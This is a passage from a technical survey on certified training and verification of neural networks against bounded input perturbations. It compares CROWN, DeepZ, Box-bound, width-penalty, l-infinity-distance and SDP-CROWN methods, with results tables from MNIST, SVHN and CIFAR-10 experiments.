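| CROWN-Soft | lower slope changes gradually | 3.24 | 65.5 | 73.0 |
| CROWN-0 | lower line always y = 0 | 3.01 | 44.6 | 82.6 |
| CROWN-0-C | as CROWN-0, with constant lower bound l if active | 1.31 | 72.4 | 85.2 |
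| CROWN-1 | lower line always y = x | 2.11 | 28.0 | 61.8 |
| CROWN-1-C | as CROWN-1, with y = x also if inactive | 0.00 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| DeepZ-Soft | DeepZ-Switch with a gradual slope | 2.75 | 60.0 | 68.5 |
| DeepZ-IBP (R) | DeepZ with Box intermediate bounds | 1.98 | 72.1 | 76.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | CROWN with Box intermediate bounds | 2.15 | 70.5 | 75.4 |
| CROWN-Soft-IBP | CROWN-Soft with Box intermediate bounds | 2.15 | 72.0 | 79.6 |

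The "soft" versions replace an abrupt switch between slopes 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid of l/u − u/l. For the interval [−0.5, 1.5], this gives a slope of 0.94, compared with 0.75 in DeepZ. A sigmoid isn't a ratio of polynomials, so the published definition of degree doesn't apply to these bounds, and Jovanović and colleagues count them as highly sensitive.

Even so, DeepZ-Soft certifies 19 points more than DeepZ-Switch on the fully connected network and 10 points more on the convolutional one. CROWN-Soft also beats CROWN on both networks, and CROWN-0-C beats CROWN-0 on both despite being less than half as tight. In all three pairs, the modification removes a jump without lowering the degree, which fits the earlier evidence from loss smoothing that jumps cause much of the harm. Continuity alone isn't enough, though. CROWN-1-C has no jumps, but its bounds are so loose that training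 fails.

Jumps in the bounds may matter mostly early in training. Jovanović and colleagues plotted the bounds of finished networks and found far fewer jumps in those networks trained with hBox or CROWN than in a normally trained network. They suggest that training had removed the jumps, but only after the jumps had already interfered with it.

They conclude that no modification outperforms Box. This is convincing for the convolutional network, where the best modification, CROWN-0-C, scores lower than nine of Box's ten random seeds. On the fully connected network, CROWN-0-C reaches 72.4%, which is higher than eight of Box's ten seeds, but with only one run per modification, the results are too close to show which method is better.

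CROWN-0-C also resembles Box in that its lower bounds on ReLU outputs are constants. Only its upper lines come from CROWN. Its success may be due to this resemblance as much as to continuity.

### Box bounds for the hidden layers

If l and u come from Box, the fraction remains but does not enter the fractions of later layers. By the recount, the degree limit of CROWN-IBP (R) then grows only linearly with depth. DeepZ-IBP (R) has the same limit because its lower lines use the same slopes as its upper lines and so add no new denominators.

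This change improves training in all six comparisons in the table, by 5 to 13 points. Among the modifications, the pair DeepZ and DeepZ-IBP (R) provides the best evidence that degree matters, since both relaxations are continuous. On the fully connected network, the recount's limit falls from 2.6 × 10¹⁰ to 1,601, and the certified share rises from 64.2% to 72.1%. Tightness, measured on a normally trained convolutional network, falls by a third. But Box intermediate bounds also favor narrow hidden intervals, as Box training does, and that could explain the gain even if degree has no effect.

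The cost is width growth. Hidden intervals again widen as fast as Box's, and the final pass can recover only part of the loss.

When verifying a finished network, by contrast, it often helps to spend more effort on the intermediate bounds. β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN by splitting unstable neurons into an active and an inactive case, can certify more than the triangle relaxation in practice. Jovanović and colleagues explain that this happens when β-CROWN optimises the slopes behind its intermediate bounds while the triangle relaxation uses fixed slopes. When both use the same fixed intermediate bounds, the triangle relaxation's final bounds are at least as good.

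### Penalising wide hidden intervals

Initialisation can narrow a network's intervals at the start of training, and a penalty can keep them narrow throughout. Neither requires a new relaxation. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) adds the squared widths of the Box intervals at every layer to the training loss. Each layer then receives a gradient from its own widths as well as the gradient propagated back from the output.

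The penalty limits the growth of interval widths. It cannot lower Box's degree in a first-layer weight shift, which is already 1. In a tighter relaxation, narrower intervals would also leave fewer unstable neurons, so the recounted degree would be lower. Morawiecki and colleagues say the penalty could be combined with such relaxations, but they test it only with Box.

The penalty's clearest benefit is that training fails less often. On a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, the verified error stayed at 100% for over 100 epochs with plain Box training but fell steadily with the penalty. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, when the radius was raised 2.5 times faster than usual, Box training converged only with the penalty. Successful Box training also narrows hidden intervals without the penalty, but adding it narrows them sooner and makes the final widths a few orders of magnitude smaller.

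The results at the end of training are mixed. The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.4 for MNIST. The small networks have four linear layers, and the medium and large ones have seven.

| Network | Standard error, Box | Standard error, with penalty | Verified error, Box | Verified error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium | 18.88% | 49.29% | 100% | 61.81% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 40.55% | 52.04% | 65.89% | 63.89% |
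| SVHN, small | 26.60% | 36.10% | 60.87% | 53.97% |
| SVHN, medium | 36.58% | 21.55% | 55.95% | 54.32% |
| SVHN, large | 20.00% | 42.62% | 52.37% | 59.16% |
| MNIST, small | 2.62% | 7.24% | 20.74% | 21.31% |
| MNIST, medium | 1.66% | 1.91% | 17.50% | 16.53% |
| MNIST, large | 1.66% | 1.62% | 15.01% | 15.58% |

The penalty lowers verified error in five of the eight rows but raises standard error in four of those five. Changing the weight of the certified loss can also lower one error while raising the other, so comparing methods using only one configuration of each can mislead, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* warns. Morawiecki and colleagues kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for plain Box training, so the penalty might do better with settings tuned for it. They suspect that the large networks overfitted under this schedule.

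The absolute numbers may also not be comparable with other work. With the penalty, the small CIFAR-10 network has a verified error of 60.12%, so Box certifies 39.9% of the images. De Palma's best certified result at the same radius, seven years later and with a larger network, is 35.05%. Something in the set-up or the evaluation probably differs, so comparisons within the table are safer.

It is also unclear how much of the narrowing reflects tighter bounds, because smaller weights narrow the true range as well as the Box interval. Morawiecki and colleagues plot the interval widths rather than their ratio to the true range.

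### Layers that cannot widen the largest interval

ℓ∞-distance networks rule out width growth by design. Instead of a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, each neuron computes the largest absolute difference between its inputs and its weights, plus a constant:

y = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

If every input moves by at most r, the absolute difference between each input and its weight changes by at most r, and so does the largest difference, which is the neuron's output. A layer's widest output interval is therefore never wider than its widest input interval. For example, if a neuron has weights 0 and 3 and both inputs lie in [0.5, 1.5], the differences lie in [0.5, 1.5] and [1.5, 2.5]. The output then lies in [1.5, 2.5], which is as wide as each input interval.

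Each class score can move by at most ε, however many layers the network has, whereas Box bounds on a ReLU network in the ten-layer example had a half-width of 32ε. An image is certified if its highest score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε, and checking this takes one ordinary evaluation of the network.

The design also limits sensitivity to the weights. Shifting every first-layer weight by at most t moves that layer's outputs by at most t, and later layers can't amplify the change. The outputs consist of maxima and absolute values of linear functions, so their degree in δ is 1. Unlike most of the modified ReLU rules, this layer limits width growth and degree without introducing jumps.

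However, such networks are harder to train. Jovanović lists them among the promising alternatives to convex relaxations, but mentions optimisation difficulties as a drawback of these approaches. One difficulty is that, under the formula, only the input with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so in a neuron with 1,000 inputs, 999 of the weights usually get a gradient of zero. The design also restricts what the network can compute, because two images whose pixels differ by at most d must receive scores that differ by at most d.

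Jovanović and colleagues report that these architectures have achieved strong results. De Palma similarly observes that networks with limited output changes still outperform certified ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

### Bounding neurons jointly

DeepZ and affine arithmetic still set the error from each unstable ReLU to its worst value separately. Bounding the neurons together can rule out combinations of worst cases that no input produces. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, does this by tracking how pairs of neurons vary together. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so it is impractical for large networks.

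*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a small part of this information to CROWN, using one extra parameter per layer. The method applies when the input region is a ball, meaning that the change to the input has a Euclidean length of at most ρ. In a ball, a large change to one input leaves less room for changes to the others. CROWN loses this constraint when it chooses its ReLU lines, because it first encloses the ball in a box. With n inputs, the corners of that box are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

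SDP-CROWN keeps CROWN's slopes but recomputes the constant term for the ball. Take a single ReLU layer whose input ball is centred at zero, and let g be the vector of slopes in the lower bound. The two constants are:

- CROWN: −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of g's negative entries
- SDP-CROWN: −ρ times the square root of the sum of their squares

The second constant is up to √n times smaller in size, and it reaches this factor when all n entries are negative and equal. (One passage in the paper calls √n the minimum improvement, but the theorem makes it the maximum.)

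Chiu and colleagues illustrate this by bounding −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) from below on a disc of radius 1. CROWN and SDP-CROWN both use slopes of −1/2, but CROWN's constant is −1 and SDP-CROWN's is −0.71. Adding the minimum of the linear part over the disc, which is −0.71 for both, gives lower bounds of −1.71 for CROWN and −1.41 for SDP-CROWN. The SDP-CROWN bound is exact. CROWN's constant is 41% larger in magnitude than SDP-CROWN's, but its full bound is only 21% larger. With n neurons instead of two, the same calculation makes CROWN's bound (1 + √n)/2 times as large as SDP-CROWN's, or 5.5 times for n = 100.

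For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. The table gives the percentage of 200 CIFAR-10 test images that each method certified. The attack column gives an upper limit on this percentage. The Lipschitz method multiplies together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a vector. The radius is 8/255 for ConvLarge and 24/255 for the others.

| Network | Withstand attack | α-CROWN | Lipschitz product | SDP-CROWN |
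|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A | 55.5 | 7.5 | 39 | 49 |
| CNN-B | 59.5 | 0 | 33 | 49.5 |
| CNN-C | 47 | 24.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| ConvSmall | 52.5 | 6 | 33 | 43.5 |
| ConvDeep | 50.5 | 22.5 | 39.5 | 46 |
| ConvLarge | 72.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 63.5 |

SDP-CROWN's gain over α-CROWN is largest on ConvLarge, which has nine linear layers and about 65,000 neurons. But the gain doesn't always increase with depth, since it is 23.5 points on ConvDeep and 37.5 on ConvSmall. On ConvLarge, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47. β-CROWN took 289 seconds and certified only 5% of images.

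Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to have a small Lipschitz product, which helps explain why even the crude bound from that product beats α-CROWN in every row. As with Box-trained networks, α-CROWN might do much better on networks trained differently.

SDP-CROWN also captures only part of what full semidefinite programming can. On a small fully connected MNIST network, where 54% of the images withstood attack, the full method certified 53% of images and SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%. The full method took about 0.3 hours per image, while SDP-CROWN took 2.5 seconds, and the full method was too slow for the other networks.

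SDP-CROWN reduces width growth but leaves the fraction u/(u − l) in the slopes. The best choice of its extra parameter adds a square root, so the published degree no longer applies. Chiu and colleagues use it to verify finished networks, not to train them. They don't claim an improvement for box-shaped input regions, where they cite Salman and colleagues' result that CROWN is already close to optimal among methods that bound each neuron separately.
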